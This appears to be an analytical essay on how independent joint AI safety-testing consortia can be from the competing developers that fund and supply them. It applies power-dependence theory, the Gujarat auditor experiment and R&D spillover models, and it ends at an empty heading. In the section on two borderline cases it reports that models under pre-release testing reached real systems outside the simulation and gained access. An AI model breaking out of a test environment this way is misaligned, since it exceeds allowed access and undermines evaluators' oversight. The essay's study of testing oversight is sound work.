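# How independent are safety-testing and compute consortia run by competing AI developers?

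## What AI developers pool, and what autonomy over safety decisions means

A frontier developer is a company that builds general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at the time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are examples. They compete for customers, staff and computing capacity, but share some of the work of finding out whether their models are dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit founded in 2023, works on common safety practices. Its member firms fund it through fees and govern it through a board of their representatives. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a joint standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* gives the hoped-for launch date as the end of 2026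 or early 2027.

A consortium is a body or standing arrangement through which two or more independent firms pool resources or tasks without merging. A member is any firm that funds, governs or supplies the consortium.

A joint testing body's autonomy is its ability to make a safety decision that a member opposes and to have that decision hold. Suppose the body finds a member's new model unsafe. It could tell only that member, warn the other members, who are the firm's rivals, or publish the finding. If it issues certificates, it could refuse one. It could also demand that the member hold the model back, but the member could say no. The further the body can go through these steps when the member wants it to stop, the more autonomy it has.

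### What goes into the pool

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, whose main concern is whether American antitrust law leaves room for such cooperation, tabulates the things that developers could do together. His table, with shared funding added, yields six things that firms can pool:

- Money: members pay fees, or fill a common fund that pays for research.
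- Compute, meaning the processing capacity (chips, data centres, cloud time) that training, running and testing a model takes: members open some of theirs to safety work.
- Evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold: members design and run them jointly.
- Access to each other's models: a developer lets a competitor probe its system, as Elon Musk of xAI proposed that rival labs do before release, according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).
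- Incident reports: members tell one another about accidents and near misses.
- Standards: members agree on technical rules for safety that all of them can adopt.

Felstead's table also includes exchanging know-how, such as methods for making models behave as intended, evaluation metrics and best practices. Developers could jointly build models for use in testing, which would combine the items above. They could also agree to pause development if a model crosses some safety threshold. Under a pause agreement, firms pool a decision, whereas the other entries are inputs to decisions. Firms can pool many inputs and still make every decision themselves.

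### Five safety decisions

Several choices shape a safety finding before anyone hears that a model is unsafe, and at least one choice remains afterward. Each of these five choices could lie with the consortium, the member or someone else.

1. Who chooses what to test? A body that looks only for help with biological weapons will not find a talent for breaking into computer networks.
2. Who decides what access the testers get? Two days with the finished product is a different examination from a month with the model before the developer has added its safeguards.
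3. Who decides who sees the results? The audience may be the developer alone, the other members, a government or the public.
4. Who sets the pass mark? Without one, a test yields a number that each reader can interpret to taste.
5. Who decides whether to delay or stop a model?

The same five questions apply to every case that follows. They need separate answers because a body is often more independent in some respects than in others. For example, a body with complete freedom to choose its tests might find that a model is far too helpful to would-be attackers. If only the developer receives the results and decides on release, it will be better informed, which may be well worth having, but it can still release the model.

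The reverse mismatch can also occur. A body may have a veto over release while its members choose which version of the model it sees and how many hours it gets. Despite its formal power, such a body will seldom have grounds to use the veto, because it is unlikely to find the evidence that would justify one. Calling either body "fairly independent" would hide the differences that matter.

### Who decides on release at present

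AI developers mostly make their own safety decisions, under frameworks they wrote themselves. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. The three differ in vocabulary and detail but share a basic design. The firm names capabilities that could do grave harm, such as substantial help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, sets levels of concern, and tests its models against those levels. When a model reaches one, the framework calls for stronger safeguards. The firm's leadership judges whether the model has reached the level and whether the safeguards suffice. Outside testers may inform these judgments but don't make them. The firm can also revise the framework, as all three have done.

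Self-government of this kind can produce restraint. Fladgate reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model at the end of September 2026 over safety concerns. Nobody had overruled OpenAI, so the episode is evidence of one firm's caution, but it does not show what would have happened if an outside body had wanted to stop the model and OpenAI had wanted to release it.

### Three meanings of independence

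People who call for "independent" testing conflate three kinds of independence. The first is the consortium's autonomy from its members, as defined above. The second is each member's autonomy from the consortium, meaning its freedom to do as it likes whatever the consortium concludes. The third is the independence of the individual tester, a person or company with no stake in the result.

A consortium's autonomy conflicts with its members' autonomy only where both claim the same decision. If the consortium can publish whatever it finds about a firm, and the firm can still release whatever it wants, both are free. Giving the consortium more autonomy reduces the firm's autonomy only when the consortium claims a say over release, and we should expect firms to resist that most strongly.

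The tester's independence is the easiest of the three to agree on. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares proposals that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published within five weeks in the summer of 2026. All three chief executives want outsiders to examine frontier models before public release, but they disagree about who should have the final say. Amodei would give a federal agency the power to block releases from the agency's first day. Hassabis prefers an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight, which would begin with voluntary reviews. Altman proposes an American-led international forum that would certify firms and countries.

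Companies that signed an AI accord with the White House, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed in December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of that month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Even if such an auditor is competent, honest and has no interest in the firm's success, its client may be the only party with the power to act on its findings.

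### Formal and actual autonomy

A consortium's formal autonomy is what its charter allows it to decide. Anyone can look this up in the bylaws, voting rules and contracts if those are public, but in this field they may not be. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had yet to release the voluntary testing framework it had completed in August.

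Actual autonomy consists of the decisions the body has made against a member's interest. The evidence for it must come from events rather than documents, such as the body publishing a finding over a member's objection, refusing a certificate that a member wanted, or getting a member to delay a release by insisting on it. In each case, the member opposed the decision and it held anyway. A delay that the member had already chosen, or a critical report that it was happy to see published, would not count.

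This is a demanding test, and its results can be ambiguous. A body that has never overruled a member may be powerless, or its members may respect it so much that they fix problems before it has to insist. These cases are hard to distinguish from outside. One way to tell them apart is to look for evidence that members acted early, such as a member changing a model after a private warning. Without such evidence, the sensible conclusion is that the body has not shown actual autonomy, which is a weaker claim than saying it has none.

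The American government's recent dealings with developers suggest that a government's actual power over them can exceed its formal power. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that a presidential order of June 2026 created a voluntary review of frontier models before launch but gave the government no authority to approve or block them. The following month, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and agencies could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. Axios counts two interventions that summer, the first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and the second over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

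Officials with no formal power over release appear to have restricted access to at least two developers' models, but the evidence is imperfect. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, a White House official told the network that the government does not provide approvals, and it is unclear how strongly either firm objected. Congress may yet give the government formal power over releases. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three bills under consideration in early December that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release of an advanced model, which they think would in effect write the administration's current practice into law.

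### Two borderline cases

Several frontier developers separately hire Irregular, a security company, to test models before release. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes running at least thousands of simulations on the model due for release and on a baseline model, usually within 48 to 72 hours. In one scenario, the model had to help a malicious employee get sensitive data from a company's production database. The name Irregular's engineers made up for the company turned out to match a real internet domain. The test environment also had a live internet connection, which Irregular says it left available unintentionally. In fewer than one in 10,000 runs, by Irregular's count, models targeted real systems outside the simulation, and some gained access.

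Irregular notified the developers concerned in late July 2026, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. The developers then went public one at a time, the first on 30 July. OpenAI published its account on 4 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, and Meta confirmed a case of its own. Google confirmed its case only in September, after a Wall Street Journal report. Constantin (2026) points out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the seemingly separate breakouts at rival companies were substantially one problem at one supplier.

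Irregular could have disclosed the fourth case much earlier. It declined to tell reporters whether there had been incidents beyond those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had announced, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular later confirmed that it had told all four developers in late July. If so, it already knew of a fourth case when it declined to answer. Irregular says it also waited to publish its report until after its customers' public statements, out of respect for their processes. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained to The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." Contractors have ordinary commercial reasons to keep their clients' confidences, and I would not read bad faith into the silence.

 

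The five questions can be applied to Irregular, which designed the scenario using its customers' views about which risks mattered. The customers supplied the models, and the testers had two or three days with them. Each customer decided when to tell the public. Irregular describes its task as assessing risk before deployment, and does not claim to have its own pass mark or any say over release.

Irregular is not a consortium by the definition above, because the developers hired it separately and pooled nothing. The shared fault does make their evaluations look somewhat like pooled ones, since all four rivals ran their models through the same scenario, but that sharing happened through the supplier. The developers had no joint rules or forum, so each made its own decision about disclosure, whereas a consortium with a rule on incident reports would have faced a single decision.

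The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models by agreement with their developers. It also had trouble that summer, when, according to Infosecurity Magazine, it detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation. The Record reports that the institute then published a technical report in which it named the models, gave the number, nature and detection times of the incidents, and promised an independent review. Irregular disclosed much less, although the comparison is somewhat generous to the institute, because its investigation found no harm and a harmless lapse can be disclosed with little risk. The report was also about how the institute ran its own tests, so it does not show that the institute would publish a damning verdict on a model if the developer objected.

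The institute is not a consortium either, because it belongs to a government and has no member firms. But like bodies with member firms, it is vulnerable because developers supply models by agreement and can stop doing so. Public money doesn't guarantee autonomy, since a government can pressure its own testers. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the institute's American counterpart has stopped publishing its research and that officials there were recently asked to report informally to the White House.

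## How dependence gives members control

A tester that needs a developer's money or models has a reason to avoid upsetting that developer, even if the developer never makes a threat. Sociologists and management scholars developed a general account of this kind of power in the 1960s and 1970s, while studying subjects as different as courtship and company mergers. Their account applies to a testing consortium with little adjustment.

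### Power as the other side's dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of treating power as something that a person or group simply has. X may dominate Y while taking orders from Z, so "X has power" means little until somebody adds over whom. Emerson therefore placed power in the relation between two parties, A and B, and derived it from dependence. B depends on A more when B cares more about goals that A can help or hinder. B depends on A less when B can reach those goals by another route, counting what the other route costs. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Emerson's premise is that this power equals B's dependence, and the same holds in the other direction:

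Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

Power of B over A = dependence of A on B

Emerson left how need and alternatives combine as an empirical question, so the equations can rank situations but can't assign numbers to them. Let A be a developer and B a tester. The tester wants money and a model to examine, which gives the developer power. If the developer wants a credible outside verdict on its model, the tester has some power too. These powers don't cancel out, so when both sides need each other badly, each has a lot of power over the other, though neither may look dominant.

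Emerson defined power as a potential, which becomes visible only when one party demands something the other would rather refuse. This is another reason a consortium's record without clashes is hard to interpret. A tester that expects a developer to object to a test might quietly drop it, and an outsider would then see neither a demand nor a refusal.

The tester's own staff may not notice that they are giving in to the developer. Emerson used the term "cost reduction" for the process in which a weaker party changes its values until giving in no longer hurts. Testers who have given up a test might come to believe that the developer's preferred test was better anyway, and could then sincerely say that nobody had pressured them. This is one way capture happens, where an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. Cost reduction makes the relationship more comfortable, but it leaves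 the weaker party just as exposed to the next demand.

To change the balance itself, somebody has to alter one side's needs or alternatives. That gives four possibilities, which for a tester would look like this:

- It can want less from the developer, for example by testing only models already on sale, which it can pay to use like any other customer.
- It can find other sources, such as new funders.
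- It can make the developer want more from it. Emerson had status in mind here, since prestige is often worth a lot to those who receive it and costs the giver little. A certificate that customers respect would serve the purpose.
- It can join with others to cut off the developer's alternatives. If governments and large customers accepted only this tester's verdict, the developer could not shop around for a friendlier one.

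These moves have drawbacks. A tester that examines only released models needs less from developers, but it gives up any chance of affecting the release.

### Importance, discretion and concentration

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik built resource dependence theory on Emerson's idea in their 1978 book *The External Control of Organizations*. The theory holds that suppliers gain control over an organisation when they provide something it needs and cannot get elsewhere. According to AcaWiki's summary of the book, three things determine how much one organisation depends on another: the importance of the resource, the supplier's discretion over how to allocate it, and the concentration of control over it.

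A tester's main resources differ on these three counts. Money is important, but many funders can supply it, and a contract can limit their discretion: a member that has signed up for five years can't lawfully stop paying after one unwelcome finding. Compute is harder to replace because few companies sell it in bulk, and some of them, such as Google, are frontier developers themselves. Access to an unreleased model creates the most dependence on all three counts. The tester can't do the test without it, only one firm has it, and that firm can refuse for any reason unless a law or contract prevents it.

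Firms try to manage their own dependence too. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) summarizes the theory as advice to managers to choose the least constraining arrangement that reduces uncertainty and dependence while preserving their firm's autonomy. The least constraining option is to keep several suppliers, followed by joining an association, forming an alliance or joint venture, and finally merging. On this view, a developer will prefer a consortium that provides useful information and requires few commitments. Members' desire for autonomy then limits what they will write into the charter, before the consortium has begun to act on it.

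An organisation can also invite a powerful supplier onto its board, hoping the supplier will come to care about the organisation's survival. Davis and Cobb describe this as trading sovereignty for support. A consortium whose board consists of members' representatives made that trade when it was founded, because the people who govern it work for the firms that supply its money and models.

The early evidence for the theory is weaker than its fame suggests. Davis and Cobb point out that much of it compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries may not hold for the firms inside them. For instance, Pfeffer and Salancik reported that competitors shared directors more often in some kinds of industry than in others, although American law has forbidden competitors to share directors since 1914. The data probably showed such ties because the industry categories were so broad that one covered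 DuPont's chemicals, Merck's drugs and Avon's cosmetics. By the 1990s executives tended to think giving a supplier a board seat was a bad idea. The theory's general claim, that organisations act to gain power and escape dependence as well as to make profits, has held up better than its specific predictions about boards.

### A tester with a $20 million budget

Suppose six developers fund a joint tester with a budget of $20 million a year. Member A pays $10 million and the other five pay $2 million each. The tester would lose half its budget if A left but only a tenth if any other member did, so A's threat to leave puts five times as much money at risk as anyone else's.

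The obvious reform is to have all six members pay the same, about $3.3 million each, so that any one exit leaves $16.7 million. If the tester needs $12 million to keep its core staff and secure its computers, member A could close it under the old plan just by leaving. With equal payments, the tester would still have $13.3 million after two departures, but a third would leave it with $10 million, which is too little to continue.

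Equal shares weaken A but strengthen the other five members, each of which can now withdraw a sixth of the budget instead of a tenth. Under the old plan, four of the small payers could leave and the tester would still have $12 million, so long as A stayed. With equal shares, no single firm can destroy the tester by withdrawing its money. This helps when one member dislikes a finding about its own model and the rest don't mind, but much less when all six dislike the same thing, such as a rule that the tester publishes every result. A reserve would help in both cases, because $10 million would replace A's original share for a year, whatever A's reasons for leaving.

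Suppose the tester wants to examine A's next model before release. The table shows what the tester would have left if A withdrew. It also adds a third plan, in which A pays nothing and the other five pay $4 million each.

| Funding plan | Budget left if A leaves | Access left to A's unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| A pays half, five others a tenth each | $10 million (50%) | None |
| Six equal payers | $16.7 million (83%) | None |
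| A pays nothing, five others a fifth each | $20 million (100%) | None |

Member A supplies all the access to its own model, however much it pays towards the tester's budget. That would still be true if the tester had sixty funders, or if a charity or government paid for everything. If A withdrew access, the tester could still examine the other five members' models, but this wouldn't help anyone worried about A's.

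A can also apply pressure without leaving. It can shorten the testers' time with the model and cite a tight schedule, perhaps truthfully. This threat is easier to carry out and harder to prove than a budget cut, because a board would notice and discuss losing a third of the budget, while a test shortened by a third may pass for ordinary logistics.

Once A has released the model, the tester can pay for access as a customer, or download the model if A has made it freely available. But customers usually get a product with its safeguards switched on, and have to use it on A's terms. By then it is also too late to delay the release. The tester therefore depends on A most in the weeks before release, when its findings could do the most good.

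Measures to secure access therefore have to limit A's discretion, since they can't reduce concentration. A could promise a fixed period of access in a contract signed before anyone knows what the tests will find. That promise would be only as strong as the penalty for breaking it, and A could decline to renew it. A law could go further. Under an approval rule like the MONITOR Act's, a firm that withheld access from the approving body would delay its own product.

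### When the developer needs the tester as well

The approval rule would leave the tester as dependent on A for access as before, but would make A dependent on the tester. *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption* (Casciaro and Piskorski, 2005) distinguishes power imbalance, which is the difference between the two sides' dependence, from mutual dependence, which is the sum. Pfeffer and Salancik's original model combined the two under "interdependence". The paper argues that resource dependence theory had become "more of an appealing metaphor than a foundation for testable empirical research", partly because of such ambiguities.

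If the tester's dependence on A scores 6 and A's dependence on the tester scores 2, the imbalance is 4 and the mutual dependence is 8. If both sides become more involved and the scores rise to 10 and 6, the imbalance is still 4, but the mutual dependence doubles to 16. The tester is no closer to equality as measured by the imbalance, but A now has much more to lose if the relationship ends.

Whether the tester's position has improved depends on how one measures imbalance. Wu et al. describe Casciaro and Piskorski's measure as the stronger party's power divided by the weaker party's. By that measure, the imbalance in the example falls from 3 to about 1.7, so the tester's position has improved. The scores are invented, and nobody has measured either quantity for AI testing.

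Casciaro and Piskorski tested their distinction between mutual dependence and power imbalance on mergers among American companies between 1985 and 2000. A company that depends on another can end the dependence by buying it. They found that mutual dependence made mergers more likely and power imbalance made them less likely. Gulati and Sytch (2007) explain that both conditions give the weaker firm a motive to acquire the firm it depends on, but a powerful partner that prefers the existing arrangement will resist. Mutual dependence gives the weaker firm a better chance of overcoming that resistance.

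The finding doesn't carry over directly, because a tester can't merge with a developer and remain an outside tester, but the mechanism might. A weak party always has reasons to want better terms, but tends to get them only if the strong party would also suffer from a break. A tester that wants guaranteed access should therefore work out what the developer would lose without it. This might be a certificate that customers or insurers insist on, or early warning of a flaw that would be expensive to discover after launch. These give the tester little leverage if the developer can get them from another tester or from its own staff. Rivalry between members can strengthen a firm's reasons both for staying and for leaving.

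### Bodies whose members are organisations

A consortium also has to govern its members as a group, and those members are themselves organisations. The organisation scholars Göran Ahrne and Nils Brunsson call such a body a meta-organisation and argue that it usually has weak authority over its members. An employer can replace most employees, but a meta-organisation has few potential members and often needs particular ones. A consortium of frontier developers, for example, would have little point without the leading developers. Members also have their own managements and resources, and any authority the meta-organisation gains is likely to reduce theirs. Meta-organisations tend to rely on consensus and voluntary rules.

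Emerson used invented numbers to reach a related conclusion, that the members a group depends on most are the most likely to leave first. He imagined a group with five members, all equally keen on it at the start, and assumed that a member this group values highly would be welcome in other groups too. The group's dependence on its most valued member is 5, while that member's dependence on the group is only 1. For the least valued member, the numbers are reversed.

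Emerson's solution is to give those members status until they need the group as much as it needs them. In his table, the top member's dependence then rises from 1 to 5 and the power advantage disappears. A consortium could try this by giving the leading developer public credit for its cooperation, which is easy to give. If the developer wants a permanent board seat or a veto instead, keeping it as a member may require giving up the authority that the consortium needed to restrain it.

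The choice of governing structure can ease the problem a little. Provan and Kenis, in *Modes of Network Governance*, distinguish three forms. Members can run a network together, one member can lead it, or they can set up a separate organisation to administer it. If members ran a testing consortium together, each would help judge its own model. If one member led it, the others would have to hand their unreleased models to a competitor. A separate organisation looks like the best of the three for testing, since it can hire staff who owe no loyalty to any single member, and the Frontier Model Forum is roughly this type. But such an organisation still depends on its members for money and models.

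Researchers studying joint ventures (companies owned by two or more parent firms) have looked more closely at how owners use their control. J. Peter Killing (1983) distinguished ventures run by one dominant parent, ventures run jointly by the parents, and independent ventures whose own managers make most decisions. Geringer and Hebert (1989) thought these labels were too coarse. They separated the mechanisms of control, such as board votes and senior appointments, from its extent (how tightly a parent controls the venture) and its focus (which activities the parent chooses to control).

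For safety testing, which activities a parent controls deserves the most attention. A parent doesn't need to control everything if it controls the one activity that matters to it, which for a developer might be publication.

These arrangements also change over time. Yan and Gray (1994), who studied joint ventures between American and Chinese partners, linked the partners' bargaining power to their control over management, and Inkpen and Beamish (1997) argued that ventures become unstable when that power shifts. Their chief example is a foreign firm that takes a local partner because it doesn't know the country, then needs the partner less once it has learned what the partner knew. A joint tester runs a similar risk, because the more thoroughly it explains its methods to members, the better they can run the same tests themselves. They can't copy its standing as an outsider, so a tester valued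 for that standing should last longer than one valued for its technique.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence that a tester's findings change when its dependence changes comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the state's environmental regulator.

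Since 1996 Gujarat had required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons and measure pollutants in its air and water. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but for textile plants, which made up most of the sample, a proper audit would have cost about 40,000. Auditors seem to have kept prices down by skipping some measurements. Plants could shop for a favourable report, so a reputation for leniency helped an auditor win business. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that its staff barely reviewed them.

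The sample consisted of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues left about half of them under the old system and put the rest, chosen at random, under a new one with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor's pay came from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
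- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings.
- In the second year pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, to compare auditors' reports with independent readings for both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant. The independent readings showed 59 per cent of plants over the limit. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, but the independent readings found 19 per cent there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

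The new system cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't arise simply because better firms were drawn to the better-paid work. An auditor's honesty evidently depended a good deal on who hired, paid and checked them.

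The new system did not make audits fully accurate. Auditors still placed 39 per cent of plants just below the particle limit, while the repeat readings put 14 per cent there. The experiment cannot show which of the four parts improved the audits, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy was introduced. This suggests that the pay may have helped, but a comparison over time is weaker evidence than random assignment.

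Plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system, mostly because of lower water pollution. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14, depending on the cap. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The reductions seem to have come from the worst polluters, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The regulator had recently cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the sample, so owners had good reason to care what an honest report would contain.

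For AI, the experiment supports a package of measures in which someone other than the developer chooses and pays the testers, the pay is enough for the work to be done, somebody else repeats a share of the tests, and accuracy is rewarded. Duflo and colleagues think the measures depend on each other, so a flat fee from a pool, for instance, does little good if the client can still pick the most lenient auditor.

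The two settings differ greatly, and Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. A pollution limit is a number, and two competent people with the same equipment can check whether a plant meets it. AI developers and testers often have no agreed pass mark, so a lenient tester may not have to falsify anything. The researchers raised the money for the Gujarat pool, so plants under the new system paid nothing and could not threaten to withhold payment, but a consortium's pool contains its members' fees. The experiment also took place under a regulator that could impose new rules on the plants, whereas members of a consortium would have to vote for a system designed to weaken their own influence.

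The biggest difference between the Gujarat audits and voluntary AI testing is access. A Gujarat plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, while a developer in a voluntary testing arrangement can withhold its model without any such penalty. Even with these penalties, between 26 and 36 per cent of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, and others risked the penalty. Plants with independent auditors were about as likely to file as the rest, so the reform made the reports far more accurate without increasing the number filed.

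## How rivalry among members changes the balance

A tester depends on its members for money and models whether or not they compete, but members that compete also care about what the others gain. If hospitals in distant cities pool their records of surgical errors, none loses patients if another learns faster. AI developers sell to the same customers, so a member may oppose a test that would help it if the test would help a competitor more. It may also welcome a finding that embarrasses a competitor.

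### Private and common benefits

In business alliances whose members join to learn, Khanna (1998) distinguishes common benefits, which go to all participants collectively, from private benefits, which go only to some. In joint safety testing, a better way of checking whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon is a common benefit, because every member can use it. A member that works out from the tests how a competitor trained its model gets a private benefit.

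Khanna, Gulati and Nohria (1998), in *The dynamics of learning alliances*, argue that the competitive side of an alliance is most severe when a firm's ratio of private to common benefits is high. Suppose two members each expect common benefits worth $10 million, but one could also gain knowledge worth $2 million for its own products, and the other knowledge worth $30 million. Their ratios are 0.2 and 3. The member with the higher ratio has good reason to send its best engineers to joint meetings to learn what they can, and the other member, if it notices, has good reason to share little.

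A member with a high ratio may still work hard on the shared task, because the work brings it close to what it wants to learn. Once it has learned this, it may leave, much as a foreign firm may drop its local partner once it knows the country.

Inkpen (2000) objects in *A note on the dynamics of learning alliances* that the framework relies on simple economic models and is somewhat disconnected from how firms manage alliances. The objection is fair, since few firms could put a figure on either kind of benefit, but the distinction still helps to rank what developers might pool. Rivals should find it easier to agree on a common format for incident reports, which offers little private gain to anyone, than on letting a competitor's engineers probe an unreleased model, which offers that competitor a great deal.

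### Joint and separate research

Rivalry also affects how much research members do, even when nobody is hiding anything. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) works out when two competing firms would do more research together than apart. In its model, the firms first choose how much research to do, then how much to produce. Research lowers a firm's production costs, and a share of that benefit, the spillover β, reaches its rival without payment. At β = 0.2, research that saves one firm a dollar per unit saves its rival 20 cents.

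Under separate research, each firm chooses the amount that maximises its own profit. Under joint research, the two choose the amounts that maximise their combined profit, but still compete for customers afterwards. Each firm's research effort, x, is then:

Separate: x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

Joint: x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

Here a is the price at which the last buyer drops out, A is the cost of making one unit before any research, b is how fast the price falls as output grows, and γ is how fast research becomes more expensive. Setting a − A = 1, b = 1 and γ = 2 gives these efforts:

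| Spillover β | Separate research | Joint research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.31 |

Firms do more research jointly than separately only when the spillover β is above one half, because β determines whether one firm's research helps or hurts its rival. In the model, each extra unit of one firm's research changes the other's output by (2β − 1)/3b. With b = 1, that is a loss of 0.2 units at β = 0.2 and a gain of 0.2 units at β = 0.8. When spillovers are small, research mainly takes business from the other firm, so two firms that decide together do less of it. When spillovers are large, a firm acting alone holds back because much of the benefit would go to its rival, so the two firms do more research when they decide together.

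A consortium can raise the spillover between its members. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) noted in a later correction that β is higher among partners than among firms that don't cooperate, and reaches 1 when partners communicate perfectly, for example in an integrated laboratory. With the numbers above, two firms that leave β at 0.2 and work apart each put in 0.26, while two that share everything and decide together each put in 0.40. General research also spills over more than work on a particular product. A National Academies publication summarises the argument of William Ouchi and Michele Bolton, who call such knowledge "leaky property" and think firms need to collaborate to produce enough of it.

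*The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models two competitors that run joint and separate research projects at the same time. In the model, joint projects make up between 20 and 80 per cent of their research, and this share grows as more knowledge spills over between the firms. Sharing information makes both kinds of research more productive. A developer could therefore join a safety consortium and still expand its own safety team.

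All these models concern research that makes products cheaper, so they apply to safety only by analogy. The analogy works best for general methods, such as a way to detect that an AI model is deceiving its testers, because a developer can't easily keep the benefits of such a method to itself. It works less well for tests of a finished AI model, which may delay the product or show that it shouldn't go on sale.

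The joint decision also maximises the members' profits, and the people an accident would hurt have no say in it. If customers prefer the safest model, each developer does some of its safety work to win customers from the others. A group deciding together might agree to do less of that work, as some car makers did with cleaner exhausts. But the formula also understates the case for cooperation, because an accident at one developer can damage trust in all of them. Each therefore gains from the others' safety work even when they share no knowledge.

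The model assumes two identical firms, but frontier developers differ from one another. *R&D and Production Behavior of Asymmetric Duopoly Subject to Knowledge Spillovers* (Lukatch and Plasmans, 2000) extends it to firms of different sizes. Even a perfect version would predict only how much research members pay for. Members could fund a large joint laboratory and still forbid it to publish its findings.

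### Evidence from consortia and joint ventures

*When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) is the best test of these ideas. It studied consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992, with usable data on about 145 of them. Branstetter and Sakakibara measured success by counting patents in the technologies each consortium targeted. They measured rivalry by counting how often members competed in the same markets, using a commercial survey of 591 narrow product markets.

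Branstetter and Sakakibara found that consortia whose members competed in more of the same markets produced fewer patents. They estimated that an increase in overlap of one standard deviation went with about 10 per cent fewer patents. But consortia with many rivals might have had weaker firms, so the researchers compared how the same firm did in different consortia. More overlap still went with fewer patents in all three of these tests, but the result was statistically significant in only one. In a smaller sample, which added survey answers about how each consortium worked, more overlap went with more patents, though that result could easily be chance. The researchers describe the effect of rivalry as weak. By contrast, consortia whose members worked on similar technologies did better in every test.

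The true effect may be larger than the data show, because fierce rivals seldom ended up in the same consortium. The government tried to combine firms with complementary skills, and many members were not direct competitors. Firms also joined consortia at a higher rate where competition was weak, according to *Formation of R&D consortia* (Sakakibara, 2002), which followed 312 Japanese firms in 74 industries from 1969 to 1992. Frontier developers compete in nearly every market they serve, so a consortium of them would involve about as much rivalry as the most competitive Japanese consortia, or more.

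The timing of the patents suggests that members kept some discoveries to themselves. Many consortia had to own the patents that came directly from their work, so a member could gain by waiting to patent a discovery until the consortium had ended. Half the consortia ended between their fourth and eighth years. In one of Branstetter and Sakakibara's comparisons, members had about 74 per cent more patents than similar outsiders in the fifth year, 14 per cent more in the eighth and 86 per cent more in the ninth.

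Branstetter and Sakakibara think the firms behaved opportunistically, though they accept that members may instead have needed time to build on what they had learned. Stricter comparisons put the whole benefit of membership at only about 5 per cent, so the pattern over time is more informative than the size of the lead. Interviews also suggest opportunism, since firms often ran their own parallel projects on technologies they thought had commercial promise. In AI, a member might similarly hold back a useful testing method if the consortium would own it or pass it to competitors.

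The consortia did better when they worked on basic research, which is further from the products that members sell. A safety consortium could likewise start with the science of measurement. But deciding whether a particular model is safe to release is about as close to a product as research can get.

Park and Russo (1996), in *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation*, found that joint ventures in the electronics industry were significantly less likely to survive if the partners competed outside the venture. The risk of failure peaked in the middle of a venture's life. If AI consortia follow the same pattern, a smooth first year would be weak evidence that rivals had learned to work together. But a venture can end without having failed at its task, and electronics firms form ventures to make money, which is not a safety tester's main purpose.

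### What members learn about each other

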